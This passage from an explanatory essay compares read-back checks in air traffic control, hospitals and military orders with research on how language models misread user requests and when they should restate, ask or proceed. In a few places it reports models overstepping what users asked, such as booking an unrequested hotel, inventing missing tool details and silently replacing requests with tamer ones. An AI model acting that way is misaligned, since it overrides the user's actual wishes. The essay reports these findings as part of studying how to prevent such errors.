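In a further 18%, the controller had said something they didn't mean, and nearly all the pilots had repeated it correctly. One controller gave a heading of 200 degrees instead of 050 and didn't notice when the pilot read back 200. Another gave one aircraft an altitude meant for a different aircraft and entered the wrong altitude in the computer, so checking the read-back against that record wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

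These percentages describe the reports rather than everyday traffic, because people rarely report an error that someone corrected on the spot. They still help to tell the failures apart. A controller's slip differs from the mistaken belief about tax law that the office manager might hold, because the controller knew the right heading and would have recognised 200 as wrong on hearing it properly. If the manager types "delete the inactive customers" but means "archive" them, a model that repeats "delete" gives the manager the same word to overlook again. The manager is more likely to notice the slip if the model says, "I will permanently remove these customers, and you will not be able to restore them."

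### Hearing what one expects

Experienced listeners miss errors partly because they hear what they expect to hear, and this misleads the pilot first. In one exchange on the tower tapes, a pilot was expecting runway 16 right when the controller told him or her to change to 16 left. The pilot read back a clearance to land on 16 right. The controller had paused before the words "change runway" but had not stressed them. The incident reports cite pilots' expectations in 13% of cases, second only to similar call signs at 15%.

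The same thing then happens to the controller. More than 99% of read-backs are correct, so a controller who assumes that the next one will be correct is nearly always right. This assumption saves effort in routine exchanges, but a controller who relies on it can miss the rare error that the check exists to catch. Cardosi and colleagues think this is the most basic cause of hear-back errors, and perhaps too obvious for people to mention in their reports. Controllers are also often planning their next instruction while the pilot is speaking. One missed an error while briefing their replacement and listening to a supervisor.

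Experience doesn't prevent the problem. A pilot with 27 years of flying reported that it was "becoming easier to 'hear' things in a clearance that are not really there". For the same reason, Cardosi and colleagues doubt that telling controllers to pay more attention would help. They suggest that controllers treat the read-back as new information and compare it with the notes on the flight. When a clearance differs from what the pilot was told to expect, they want the controller to stress the difference, for example by saying the runway twice.

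This finding probably carries over to language models better than any of the error rates. If a model usually understands its user, the user will learn to expect correct restatements, and with each one will become less likely to notice the next misreading. Improving the model could therefore make the user worse at catching its mistakes. This needs to be tested in experiments with users, because they read text, whereas controllers listen to speech under time pressure.

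### What happens after a missed error

Missing an error in a read-back very rarely causes an accident. Chen and colleagues estimated that there was one runway incursion, meaning an unauthorised aircraft on a runway, for every 163,000 read-back errors that controllers failed to correct. The estimate is rough because it assumes one error an hour on each frequency at about 500 towers around the clock, but that rate comes from tapes of moderate and busy periods. It probably overstates the number of errors and so understates the risk of each one. Even if the number of errors were ten times too high, there would be only one incursion for every 16,300 missed errors.

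One reason is that some pilots who misspeak have still understood the clearance and fly it correctly. Another is that the read-back is only one of several safeguards, and controllers also keep watching where the aircraft go. In one case on the tower tapes, a pilot confused the runway number with the heading, the controller missed it, and the controller later had to correct the aircraft's course. Missing an error in a language model's restatement could matter more, because a deletion leaves no time for correction as a wrong turn does.

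Lieber (2020), in *Communications Between Air Traffic Controllers and Pilots During Simulated Arrivals*, had six retired controllers each handle three 25-minute scenarios. One had four or five aircraft at a time, another had ten to twelve, and the third was as busy as the second but added problems such as an aircraft with no working radio. Lieber counted a departure from closed-loop communication whenever pilots sent two messages in a row or the controller did. Runs with more departures also had more loss of separation, meaning that aircraft came closer together than the rules allow (r = 0.60).

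That correlation is weak support for read-back. Busier traffic was associated with both more departures from the expected order of speakers (r = 0.79) and more loss of separation (r = 0.69). Once Lieber accounted for traffic, the departures did not significantly improve the prediction of loss of separation. Most of them were also harmless, as when one pilot finished talking and another called in. Lieber measured who spoke after whom, so a pilot who read back the wrong altitude when a read-back was due would not have added to the count.

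Interrupted exchanges that nobody finished might be a more telling measure. They rose from an average of 0.2 per run in light traffic to 1.5 in heavy traffic and 3.3 in heavy traffic with unexpected problems. Yet loss of separation was worse on average in heavy traffic without the added problems. Eighteen runs by six people are too few to settle whether abandoned exchanges cause danger. The results suggest that people leave more exchanges unfinished when they are overloaded, which is also when they are most likely to make mistakes.

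### Hospital teams

Hospital staff use a similar exchange with each other, which AHRQ calls a check-back. In one of its examples, a team member calls out that a patient's blood pressure has fallen from 90/60 to 80/48, a colleague repeats the figures, and the first person says "Correct". In the telephoned order for amoxicillin, the nurse enters the dose in the chart before reading it back, so the physician checks the order that other staff will follow, not only what the nurse remembers.

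AHRQ also warns that recipients may not read emails and text messages promptly, and that a typing error or autocorrect can change a message's meaning. Writing a message down prevents mishearing but gives the sender no evidence that anyone has understood it.

AHRQ's guidance supports check-backs with reasoning and examples. It says they play a key role in reducing misunderstandings, but it gives no figures for how many orders staff repeat wrongly, how many of those errors colleagues correct or how long the exchange takes. Lieber cites research on medical teams in which tasks became less clear when people did not close the loop, with a risk of injury to patients. The aviation figures can't be used instead, because a ward differs from a radio frequency in ways that could raise or lower the rates. A nurse can see the patient and ask a question without blocking anyone else, but several people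 may be talking at once.

The incident reports show what kind of mistake a check-back would not correct. Suppose a physician means to order 500 mg of amoxicillin but says 875. The nurse correctly reads back 875, and the physician has to notice the slip. Repeating the order also wouldn't help if the physician had chosen the wrong drug. Likewise, a language model's accurate restatement of a mistaken request doesn't correct it.

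### When a military order no longer fits

A soldier may receive an order hours or days before acting on it, and by then the enemy may have done something the commander did not foresee. Commanders therefore add a statement of intent, giving the operation's purpose and the result they want, so that subordinates can choose well when the plan fails. The US Army took the idea from a German tradition in which commanders gave up some control so that officers would act on their own judgement. Military intent is narrower than a user's intent, which also includes unstated limits and wishes.

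Armies also check whether subordinates have understood their orders. Crissman (2022), in *I Don't Know What I've Said Until You Tell Me*, names two methods, the confirmation brief and the backbrief, in which subordinates tell the commander how they understand the order and plan to carry it out. A backbrief is closer than a pilot's read-back to a language model restating a request, because the subordinate describes a plan in their own words.

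An experiment in four active-duty US Army battalions tested how far such understanding went. Each battalion commander wrote a full order for a defensive battle, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back. The researchers then gave every company commander two reports of events that the order did not cover. In one, the company could no longer carry out its task but could still serve the battalion's larger aim. In the other, the company had succeeded easily and its commander had to decide what to do next. The researchers had already asked the battalion commanders what they would expect their subordinates to do.

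The battalion commanders judged that the responses matched their intent in 17 of 32 cases, or 53%. That count was generous because it included three cases in which the company commander had misread the information and reached the right decision by luck. It also included three in which the decision was substantially different, but the battalion commander accepted it because the subordinate was thinking along the right lines. Without those six, the responses matched in 11 of 32 cases, or 34%.

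All these officers had briefed their plans back to the person who wrote the order, and each statement of intent held enough information to guide them. Unlike the commanders who chose well, those who chose badly generally did not refer to it. How long an officer had served under the battalion commander, from one week to 21 months, made no clear difference. Sometimes the company commander and battalion commander disagreed about the meaning of a standard military term such as "delay", so a company commander could have repeated the order word for word and still understood it differently.

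The study covered only 16 company commanders and had no comparison group that skipped the briefing, so it can't show how much the briefing helped. At least one mismatch was a tactical mistake rather than a misunderstanding, because the officer decided to move his unit when there was no time to do so. Still, a match rate between a third and a half is low for professionals who had a week to prepare, and it should lower confidence that someone who can present a good plan has also understood the reason for it.

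Someone can repeat an order correctly without grasping its purpose, because the same order can serve different purposes. Suppose a commander tells a company to hold a bridge. The purpose might be to stop the enemy from crossing, or to keep the bridge intact for friendly troops. A captain with either purpose in mind would say "We will hold the bridge until morning," and the commander would approve. The difference appears only when the company can't hold out any longer. The captain should then destroy the bridge if the purpose was to stop the enemy, but doing so would defeat the purpose if friendly troops needed to use it.

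A better test is to ask people what they would do. In *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007) had people rank possible courses of action in a simulated law enforcement task. They measured how far two people shared an interpretation of the leader's intent by how closely their rankings agreed. The results supported the idea that intent is easier to share when the leader states the underlying values. For the office manager, that could mean telling the model that keeping every record matters more than a tidy table.

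### From clearances to requests

Read-back works best when both people share a small vocabulary and the message contains only a few items from it. A controller listening for a heading, an altitude and a speed can tell whether the read-back is complete. "Clean up the customer table" has no such list of items to check, and neither does a request of several pages with examples and exceptions. The items most likely to matter, such as the audit, may not be in the request.

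Even in aviation, checking a read-back takes more than matching words. Chen and colleagues wanted software to compare each clearance with its read-back and alert the controller to errors. In the 150 exchanges they studied at John F. Kennedy airport, most read-backs differed from the clearance in ways that needed no correction. One pilot left out an instruction to turn right onto a taxiway, and the controller let it pass, perhaps because a right turn was the only sensible option. The controller could ignore the difference because both of them knew the airport. When a model restates a request in new words, every sentence will differ from the original, and the user has to decide which differences matter.

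The two checks also deal with different kinds of error. Pilots mostly mishear or forget, and repeating the numbers exposes those mistakes. A model is more likely to go wrong over what the words mean or what they leave out. The low error rate of pilots is therefore almost no evidence of how often models misread requests, and the controllers' correction rates are at best a warning about how much a human check can miss. The battalion experiment is a closer comparison, since its officers also had a long written order and were free to decide how to carry it out. Its results suggest checking a model's understanding on a case the request did not mention, such as a customer who has bought nothing for two years but still owes the company money.

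## How language models misread requests, and whether rephrasing corrects them

How often a language model misreads a request depends heavily on how the request arrives. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that GPT-5.2 solved about 91% of their tasks when it received each request whole, but only 48.5% when the same requests came in pieces over several messages. Developers have tried to prevent such errors by having a model rewrite the request before acting on it, with no person checking the rewrite. This works fairly well when the user has said everything that matters in a scattered or confusing way. Rewriting can't fix a request that leaves out something important, and it can do harm by making a guess look like an instruction.

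### Kinds of misreading

A model can guess wrongly about an unstated requirement, choose one reading of an ambiguous request without telling the user, drop a constraint, or answer a more familiar question than the one the user asked.

Yang and colleagues measured how well models guess unstated requirements, using 60 requirements across three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. They counted a requirement as guessed if the model met it at least 98% of the time without being told to. Models guessed 41.1% of requirements overall, but 70.7% of those about format, such as opening with a summary, probably because so many users want the same thing. The reasoning model o3-mini guessed 44.7% of all the requirements, so reasoning before answering helped only a little. Updates can also change what a model guesses, which can surprise users who have learned what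 it tends to assume. For example, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce text that a reader can skim between its May and August 2024 versions.

Writing every requirement into the prompt creates a different problem, because models followed the requirements less reliably as the list grew, with accuracy falling by up to 19%. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) reports that models also give too much weight to the first and last messages of a conversation, so they are more likely to miss a limit mentioned in the middle. A model can also recall a constraint correctly and still break it, so not every broken constraint is a misreading.

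Models often resolve an ambiguity without flagging it. The research agents described earlier usually continued and showed no sign of having detected a gap in the query. *RECAP* (Mitra, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which a user wants to book a flight from Denver to Seattle and get information about hotels, and the planning model books a hotel as well as the flight.

Liu and colleagues argue that when a request is unclear, models fall back on what an average user would mean. They don't measure how often this happens, but their claim fits the finding that models guess common formatting preferences far better than requirements that apply only in special cases. A model can also replace a request with a more acceptable one. Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, had models rewrite users' messages from real chatbot conversations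 that had left the users dissatisfied. When a user had asked for explicit or inappropriate writing, the models often produced a tamer request that no longer matched what the user wanted.

### When a request arrives in pieces

Laban and Hayashi took tasks that models normally solve and split each request into small pieces, which a simulated user sent one message at a time. One task asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and gives the numbers in later messages.

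When requests were split across several messages, performance fell by an average of 39% across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they received all the pieces together as a list, so splitting the requests had lost little information. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, spreading the request over just two messages was enough to cause the problem.

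The main cause seems to be answering too early. A model fills the gaps with assumptions, proposes a full solution, and then relies on that solution when it gets new information. In the snowball problem, a model given the rate and the target but not the melting might answer "three hours". When told about the melting, it may patch that answer instead of working out the right one, five hours. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the others. Their replies were a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

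The models could still solve most of these tasks, but the same model could succeed in one run and fail in the next. On average, the gap between a model's best and worst runs on the same request more than doubled, to about 50 percentage points, while its best runs got only 16% worse.

Newer models have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues repeated the test on four of the tasks, this time revealing the pieces in a logical order. GPT-5.2 scored 48.5%, lower than the much older GPT-4o-mini's 53.6%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's score fell from 94.7% to 60.8%.

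These figures measure failed tasks rather than misreadings, but the models solved most of the same tasks when they got the whole request at once, so most of the loss must come from how they pieced the request together. How often this happens to real users is harder to say. Many people would object to a wrong assumption, which the simulated users never did. On the other hand, the simulated users always supplied everything the model needed by the end, and real users often don't.

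### Testing whether intent or wording drives the answer

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model understood the request, since the model may have recognised a familiar kind of question. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, propose a test that doesn't depend on correct answers. By their definition, a model understands what users want if its answers stay the same when users express the same intent in different words, and change when the intent changes. A model's answers can vary even when the prompt doesn't, so the test compares whole distributions of answers.

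They ask a model for numerical estimates and divide the variation in its answers into three parts:

total variance = variance between intents + variance between phrasings of the same intent + variance between repeated answers to the same prompt

Suppose a model estimates how much water a group needs for a day's hike. For two people, its average answer is 5 litres with one phrasing and 7 with another. For six people, the averages are 13 and 15. Repeated answers to any one prompt have a variance of 3. The averages for the two group sizes are 6 and 14, so the variance between intents is 16. Each phrasing's average is 1 litre away from the average for its group size, so the variance between phrasings is 1. The total is 20, of which intent accounts for 80%, phrasing for 5% and chance for 15%.

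A single index takes the harmonic mean of two of these comparisons. The first is intent's share of all the variation, here 0.80. The second is intent's share of the variation that intent and phrasing together explain, here 16/17, or about 0.94. This gives an index of about 0.86. The index is low if the model reacts to wording or hardly reacts to anything.

Kunievsky and Evans wrote estimation questions about transport, personal finance, health, logistics and social planning. Each question had 12 versions with different intents, and they produced 10 phrasings of each version by translating it through several languages and back into English. Five LLaMA and Gemma models answered each prompt 25 times, giving about 1.77 million usable answers.

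Intent accounted for roughly 20% of the variation in the two smallest LLaMA models and roughly 50% in the three larger models. Size wasn't the only factor, since the 12-billion-parameter Gemma did about as well as the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording. In the small ones, most of the variation was chance, so intent and wording explained little of it.

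The test covers only one part of understanding. A model that takes every phrasing of "clean up the customer table" as a request to delete records is consistent, but wrong for an office manager who wants to keep them. The test also usually changes the user's intent by changing a stated number, such as someone's income in a tax question, and a model can respond to that number without grasping a purpose the user has left out. The test included no reasoning models, so its results are not direct evidence about them.

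Comparing the plans a model makes from two phrasings of the same request could still be useful before a risky action. If the plans differ, at least one is wrong and the user should look at both. Matching plans are not proof that the model understood the request, because it may have made the same mistake twice.

### Rephrase and Respond

The simplest way to correct a misreading without human help is to tell the model to restate the question before answering it. *Rephrase and Respond* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) begins with a question that GPT-4 often got wrong: whether Mother Teresa was born in an even month. She was born in August, the eighth month, but GPT-4 sometimes took "even month" to mean a month with an even number of days, and August has 31.

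In the one-step version of Rephrase and Respond, a single prompt asks the model to rephrase and expand the question and then answer it. In the two-step version, one model rephrases the question, and then the same model or another one answers it using both the original and the rephrased wording. A strong model can therefore clarify questions for a weaker one.

Deng and colleagues tried the one-step version with GPT-4 on ten tasks, and average accuracy rose from 64.95% to 89.77%. Accuracy rose from 58% to 84% on whether famous people were born in even months, and from 21% to 87% on joining the last letters of four names, but only from 84.1% to 85.5% on a set of common-sense questions. Weaker models gained less from the two-step version when they rephrased for themselves, and GPT-3.5 and Vicuna did slightly worse on a task about sports.

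Only some of this gain can come from correcting misreadings. The question about even months is ambiguous, at least to a model, but an instruction to join the last letters of four names leaves little to misunderstand. Asking a model to expand the question also lets it work through the problem before answering, which would help even if it had understood the question from the start.

Repeating a question word for word also helps, even though it doesn't clarify the question. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave models the prompt twice. When the models didn't reason step by step, accuracy improved significantly in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and got significantly worse in none. The researchers explain that these models process each word using only the text before it, so a second copy lets them process each of its words using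 the whole request.

The benefit nearly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step. Repetition then helped in 5 of 28 combinations, hurt in one, and made no significant difference in the rest. Leviathan and colleagues observe that reasoning models often learn to repeat parts of the request on their own, but don't report how often. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) cites a related result by Meincke and colleagues, who found that an instruction to think step by step helps ordinary models but does almost nothing for dedicated reasoning models. Neither experiment tested Rephrase and Respond on a reasoning model, but both suggest that an instruction to rephrase adds much less now than it did for GPT-4 in 2023.

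Deng and colleagues also mention that a rephrased question lets people see how the model understood it. This may be the more lasting use of rephrasing, because better reasoning doesn't show users which interpretation the model chose.

### Rewriting a conversation before planning

Mitra and colleagues at Megagon Labs tested rewriting on longer conversations, in which people change their minds, go off topic or ask for several things at once. They used language models to write 810 conversations between a user and an assistant. Some included these complications, some had an underspecified goal, and others had a clear one.

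The main comparison used a sample of 150 conversations. GPT-4o planned the task from the raw conversation, a plain summary or a guided rewrite. For the guided rewrite, the model was instructed to find the user's latest goal, leave out anything irrelevant and make reasonable assumptions where the goal was underspecified. People then compared the plans in pairs. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each kind of input won and lost, and the rest were ties.

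| What the planner received | All conversations: won / lost | Goal changed: won / lost | Goal underspecified: won / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw conversation | 16.7 / 27.1 | 21.4 / 19.1 | 12.5 / 32.5 |
| Plain summary | 13.8 / 26.7 | 2.4 / 50.0 | 20.0 / 10.0 |
| Guided rewrite | 31.9 / 8.6 | 50.0 / 4.8 | 17.5 / 7.5 |

The guided rewrite helped most when the user's goal had changed. In one conversation, a user looking for an Italian restaurant decides on Mexican food instead. The plan made from the raw conversation still includes searches for pizza and pasta. A good rewrite gives the planner only the current request.

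Overall, a plain summary did no better than the raw conversation, and it did far worse when the goal had changed. In its own account, *The Missing Layer in Agentic AI Planning*, Megagon Labs says that rewriting methods consistently beat the raw conversation, which is true of the guided rewrite but not of the summary.

When the goal was underspecified, the guided rewrite did no better than the summary. Mitra and colleagues attribute this to conversations in which the user seemed to start a new request but was refining the old one. Training the rewriter on people's preferences between plans improved it further. On conversations not used in training, the trained rewriter won 48.9% of comparisons with the guided rewrite and lost 22.2%.

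The method has a deeper problem with underspecified requests because language models wrote the conversations, so there was no real user whose wishes could settle which plan was right. The judges had to infer the goal from the same text as the rewriter, and they could prefer a plausible guess even if a real user making the same request would have wanted something else.

### Restating what the user has already said

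Laban and Hayashi tried two simple fixes for requests split across several messages. In one, the simulated user added a final recap of everything they had said. In the other, the user repeated all the earlier pieces in each message before adding a new one. The table shows average scores on four tasks.

| How the request arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole, in its original form | 86.8 | 93.0 |
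| Whole, as a list of pieces | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| In pieces | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| In pieces, with a final recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| In pieces, repeating earlier ones each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The final recap recovered 44% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o. Repeating the earlier pieces every time recovered 31% and 18%, respectively. Laban and Hayashi call the final recap unrealistic because nobody in a real conversation knows which message will be the last. That objection matters less for an agent about to delete something, because it can restate the request just before acting.

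GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with the recap than with the list of pieces, although both contained the same information. The main difference was that the recap followed a conversation that included the model's own earlier answers. Even a complete and accurate restatement may therefore fail to correct a model when its old mistakes are still in its input.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tests this explanation more directly. A separate model writes a statement of the task from the user's messages alone, then checks the assistant's earlier work against it. If the model finds a problem, it replaces the conversation with the statement and the work it judged correct. On 107 database tasks, GPT-5.4-mini scored 56.1% with the full conversation and 75.7% with this replacement. On 100 coding tasks, the score rose from 83% to 92%.

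A faithful summary of the whole conversation did not help. With the summary, scores on the same database tasks were between 47.7% and 53.3%, slightly below those with the full conversation. Such a summary also preserves the assistant's wrong assumptions. Liu and colleagues found much the same with GPT-4o-mini, whose score rose only from 53.6% to 54.7% with a plain summary.

Liu's group did much better with a rewriting model that followed rules drawn from a few solved examples. It recovered more than half of the loss for all three models they tested. One of the rules was to take facts only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies. Two different methods therefore support building the restatement from what the user said and leaving out what the model has assumed.

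That advice needs care when a model uses tools, because the results of its actions may appear only in its own messages. In simulated calls to a telephone company's support line, removing the assistant's messages cut the success rate to zero, since the model lost the results of every check it had run. The more careful method, rebuilding the conversation, avoided that collapse but gave no improvement. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 68.4% of runs with the full conversation and 57.9% with the rebuilt one, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent editing a database should restate the task from the user's words but keep its record of what it has already changed.

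### What a rewrite cannot supply

All these methods rearrange information that the user has already given. Suppose that, of 100 managers who type "clean up the customer table", 70 want the formatting fixed and 30 want inactive customers removed. If the model has the same text and context for all 100, no rewriting method can tell the two groups apart. Its best strategy is to always choose the more common meaning, which will be wrong for 30 managers. A stronger model might estimate the 70% more accurately, but it still couldn't determine which meaning a particular manager intended.

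Liu and colleagues make a similar argument and suggest using a person's past conversations to fill the gap. That could work if the manager has mentioned the audit before. Their experiment doesn't test this, because its rules came from benchmark tasks rather than a particular user's habits, and the user had supplied everything the task needed by the last message. The large gains show that models can learn to combine scattered facts, but leave open whether they can infer a wish nobody has expressed.

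Rewriting models often add guesses. In the study by Sarkar and colleagues, GPT-4o rewrote users' messages, answered them and judged the results, rating its new answers above the original ones about 80% of the time. The researchers checked 100 of the rewrites themselves and judged that 74 clearly kept the user's intent, but they also found possible assumptions in 74 of the 100 conversations, such as that the user had Excel 2016. They thought most of the assumptions were very plausible, but plausibility had no clear connection with whether the new answer was better. They couldn't ask the original users what they meant, so they could judge only whether a rewrite looked faithful.

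A rewrite that states a wrong guess without any sign of doubt can make the guess harder to correct. Suppose a rewriting model turns a manager's request to "clean up the customer table" into "Delete all customers who have placed no order in the past two years, then correct the formatting of the remaining records." This is clearer than the original request, but it isn't what the manager meant. A second model that receives only the rewrite has no indication that the original was ambiguous, and so no reason to ask about it. If the manager then adds, "The accountants need the old accounts for the audit," the model may export a copy for the accountants and delete the customers anyway, because it interprets the new information as if the original guess were correct.

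*Agentic Context Management* found this kind of carry-over even in a model whose job was to check the work. When the checking model restated the task from the user's messages alone, the assistant solved 53% of a set of difficult coding tasks. When the checking model could also see the assistant's earlier messages, the assistant solved only 11%, less than the 16% it solved with no help. On database tasks, the success rate fell from 32% to 8%. Telling the checking model to rely only on the user's requirements did not close the gap. The drops are large, but their exact sizes are uncertain because the results come from single runs on small sets of tasks.

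Keeping the manager's original words next to the rewrite, as two-step Rephrase and Respond does, gives the second model a chance to notice the difference. Starting again from the original words removes the old guess, but the model may repeat it because the request is still unclear about whether to keep the old accounts. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that early in a conversation, when a model has little information, it should ask a follow-up question instead of guessing.

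## When to restate, when to ask a question and when to go ahead

A model can handle an unclear request in several ways. It can ask a follow-up question, go ahead without comment, state its assumptions and go ahead, restate the request and wait for approval, or start work and check with the user partway. The best choice depends on how likely the model is to be wrong, how serious a wrong start would be and how much of the user's time the check would take. Developers can't rely on the model alone to make this choice, because models often fail to detect that information is missing.

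### What speaks for each choice

Going ahead without restating the request or asking a question does the user no harm when the model is right. It suits clear requests and work that is quick to undo, because the user can see from the result how the model understood the request. But a result can look good and still answer a different question. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* reports that removing a detail such as the period or population from a research question often made the agents' answers less useful. The sources they cited still supported their claims about as well as before, so a reader could not have spotted the problem by checking the citations.

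A model that states its assumptions and carries on doesn't have to wait for a reply, and the user can still interrupt. But the user may not read the assumption until the work is finished. In three of the four conditions in the same experiments, agents that stated an assumption lost more quality than agents that showed no sign of noticing the gap. Agents may notice mainly the gaps that are hardest to fill, so this probably doesn't mean that stating assumptions does harm. There was also no user to correct the assumptions, so the experiments could not test the main reason for stating them.

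When a model restates a request and waits for the user's approval, the user can check its interpretation before it acts. This can expose a gap in understanding that the model hasn't noticed, provided the restatement is specific enough to commit the model to a plan. But the user has to read and answer every time, and a user who approves by habit will catch few mistakes.

A clarifying question works better than a restatement when the model has identified which point is unclear. Take again the 100 managers who type "clean up the customer table", 30 of whom want inactive customers removed. If the model restates the request as a formatting job, those 30 have to notice that removal is missing and object. If half of them do, the other 15 get the wrong result. If the model asks, "Should I keep customers who no longer order, or delete them?", each manager has to choose. Both checks take one reply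 from each manager, but a manager can't answer the question with just "yes". The model can only ask this question if it has identified deletion as a possibility.

Checking with the user partway through a task lets them judge real work instead of a description of it. This suits long tasks with many steps that can go wrong, but some of the work may already be wasted by then.

### A break-even rule for waiting

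Waiting for confirmation saves time on average when

chance of misreading × catch rate × time lost to a wrong start > time the check takes

Suppose, using invented figures, that the model misreads 5% of requests like this one, that the check gets 36% of those misreadings corrected in time (the catch rate from the earlier example) and that a wrong start wastes 30 minutes. Each check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.36 × 30 minutes, or about 32 seconds. If the manager can read and approve a restatement in 15 seconds, 100 checks take 25 minutes and prevent 54 minutes of wasted work.

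The result depends heavily on the loss. The table keeps the other two figures the same.

| What a misreading would cost (invented) | Longest check worth making |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes to undo an edit | 2 seconds |
| 30 minutes of wasted work | 32 seconds |
| 8 hours restoring a database | 8 minutes 38 seconds |
| 80 hours rebuilding deleted accounts from old invoices | 1 hour 26 minutes |

Nobody can read a restatement in two seconds, so the model should make the small edit and let the manager undo it if necessary. For the permanent deletion, even a careful review is easily worth the time. That would remain true if the model misread one request in 1,000 instead of one in 20, because it would still be worth spending up to about 1 minute 44 seconds on a check.

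Making the action reversible is often better than checking it. If a backup takes a minute and cuts the possible loss from 80 hours to 30 minutes, the check is worth 32 seconds instead of 86 minutes. The backup also protects against misreadings that the manager would have missed.

The rule leaves out some things that matter. The time a check takes includes any time the work spends waiting, so a 15-second approval becomes an hour's delay if the manager is at lunch. Some losses, such as failing an audit or sending a private email to the wrong person, are hard to express in minutes. A small chance of ruin can also have the same average loss as a large chance of inconvenience, but most people would accept extra delay to avoid ruin. The chance of misreading and the catch rate will usually be guesses, so the rule works better for obvious cases than for close ones.

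### Placing checks in a long task

A user can check a task with many steps after every step, only at the end, or at some interval in between. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out how to space the checks so that the whole task takes as little time as possible.

In a first study, eight people supervised agents on five tasks, including planning a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. They usually checked the final result and, if it was wrong, went back through the steps to find the first error. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid everything from that step onward. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. One said that if the agent had stopped earlier, "maybe I could have clarified what my intentions were".

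The mathematical model follows this pattern of confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing. Suppose the user last verified step *i* and will next check after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task correctly is the sum of three parts:

- the time the check at *j* takes
- the chance that every step since *i* is right, times the expected time from *j* to the end
- for each step *m* that might contain the first error, the chance that it does, times the time needed to find and correct the error, redo steps *m* to *j* and finish the task from there

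For instance, if each step has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that the first error comes at the third step is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find, for every possible position, where the next check should come. Checks should be more frequent when steps are less accurate or take longer to redo, and less frequent when the checks themselves take longer.

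One of the study's tasks, editing images, had 12 steps, each taking the agent about 10 seconds to redo. If the first step is wrong and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 120 seconds of work. If the user checks after step 4, the agent has to redo only 40 seconds. But if the error is in the last step, the agent has to redo 10 seconds of work whether or not the user checked earlier.

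The model assumes that work is either right or wrong, that one error spoils everything after it, and that the user looks for errors from the last verified step onward. It also assumes that users always recognise an error at a checkpoint, which makes checks look more useful than they are. The first eight participants missed an error in five of their 40 trials. Two of these involved hotel bookings, where it wasn't clear whether paying slightly more for better transport counted as a mistake. Misreadings are often hard to recognise as errors too, because the work may be a good answer to the wrong request.

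### The study of 48 users

Zhou's group then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that were shopping online, editing images and playing a cooking game. Each person did similar versions of each task with intermediate checks placed by the model and with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 seconds to 228.9, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. Most (77%) disagreed that the checks disrupted their work.

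Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the agent's error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. A misread request is usually an early error, since every later step depends on it, so this result favours checking the goal before work starts. However, the study did not test restatement. Participants knew the goal and were looking for scripted mistakes in how the agent carried it out, such as failing to replace an out-of-stock item.

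The 13.54% saving also comes from pairs of runs that all contained an error. Each participant had one extra run without an error, only to keep them from expecting an error every time. When nothing is wrong, extra checks can only add time. The error rates used to place the checks were also high, and implied that an agent would finish only about a third of the tasks without a mistake. An agent that rarely fails needs fewer checks, and the average saving would be smaller.

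The model includes only time, and it assumes that the agent can redo a wrong step, which isn't possible after a permanent deletion. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions also include money and risk, and require a check before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent seems. That agrees with the break-even rule, under which a large enough possible loss justifies a check even when an error is very unlikely.

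### Whether models notice that something is missing

A clarifying question helps only if the model notices that information is missing, asks for the right information and uses the answer. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) tests these three abilities separately, using real software problems with information removed. The models had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones. A model that can't tell them apart will either interrupt people who have already said enough or start work without something it needs.

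Other experiments found the same weakness. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), agents tended to make up missing details that their tools needed instead of asking for them. In another test, all ten models asked too seldom, and the problem got worse as conversations went on. Telling a model to ask more is not enough. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), models guided by prompts alone either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to bring out the missing information.

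Training can help models ask more useful questions and recognize when not to ask. Li and colleagues reward a model's question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. "Can you tell me more?" earns little reward if the reply adds nothing useful. A second reward depends on whether the request was ambiguous, so that the model also learns when not to ask.

*CLEAT* (2026) reports on another trained agent, which asked a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and complete instructions, it decided correctly whether to ask 83.95% of the time. This was the best result among the methods compared, but the agent was still wrong on about one instruction in six. Some methods asked about equally often but differed a good deal in how often they were right to ask, so counting questions is a poor way to judge a model.

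A relevant question is still useless if the user doesn't know the answer. An office manager can say whether to keep old accounts but probably not which text encoding the database should use. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied which questions about software tasks users could answer and which information most helped the model succeed. When the user can't answer, the model should look for the information itself or choose a safe default.

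### What an answer is worth, and when

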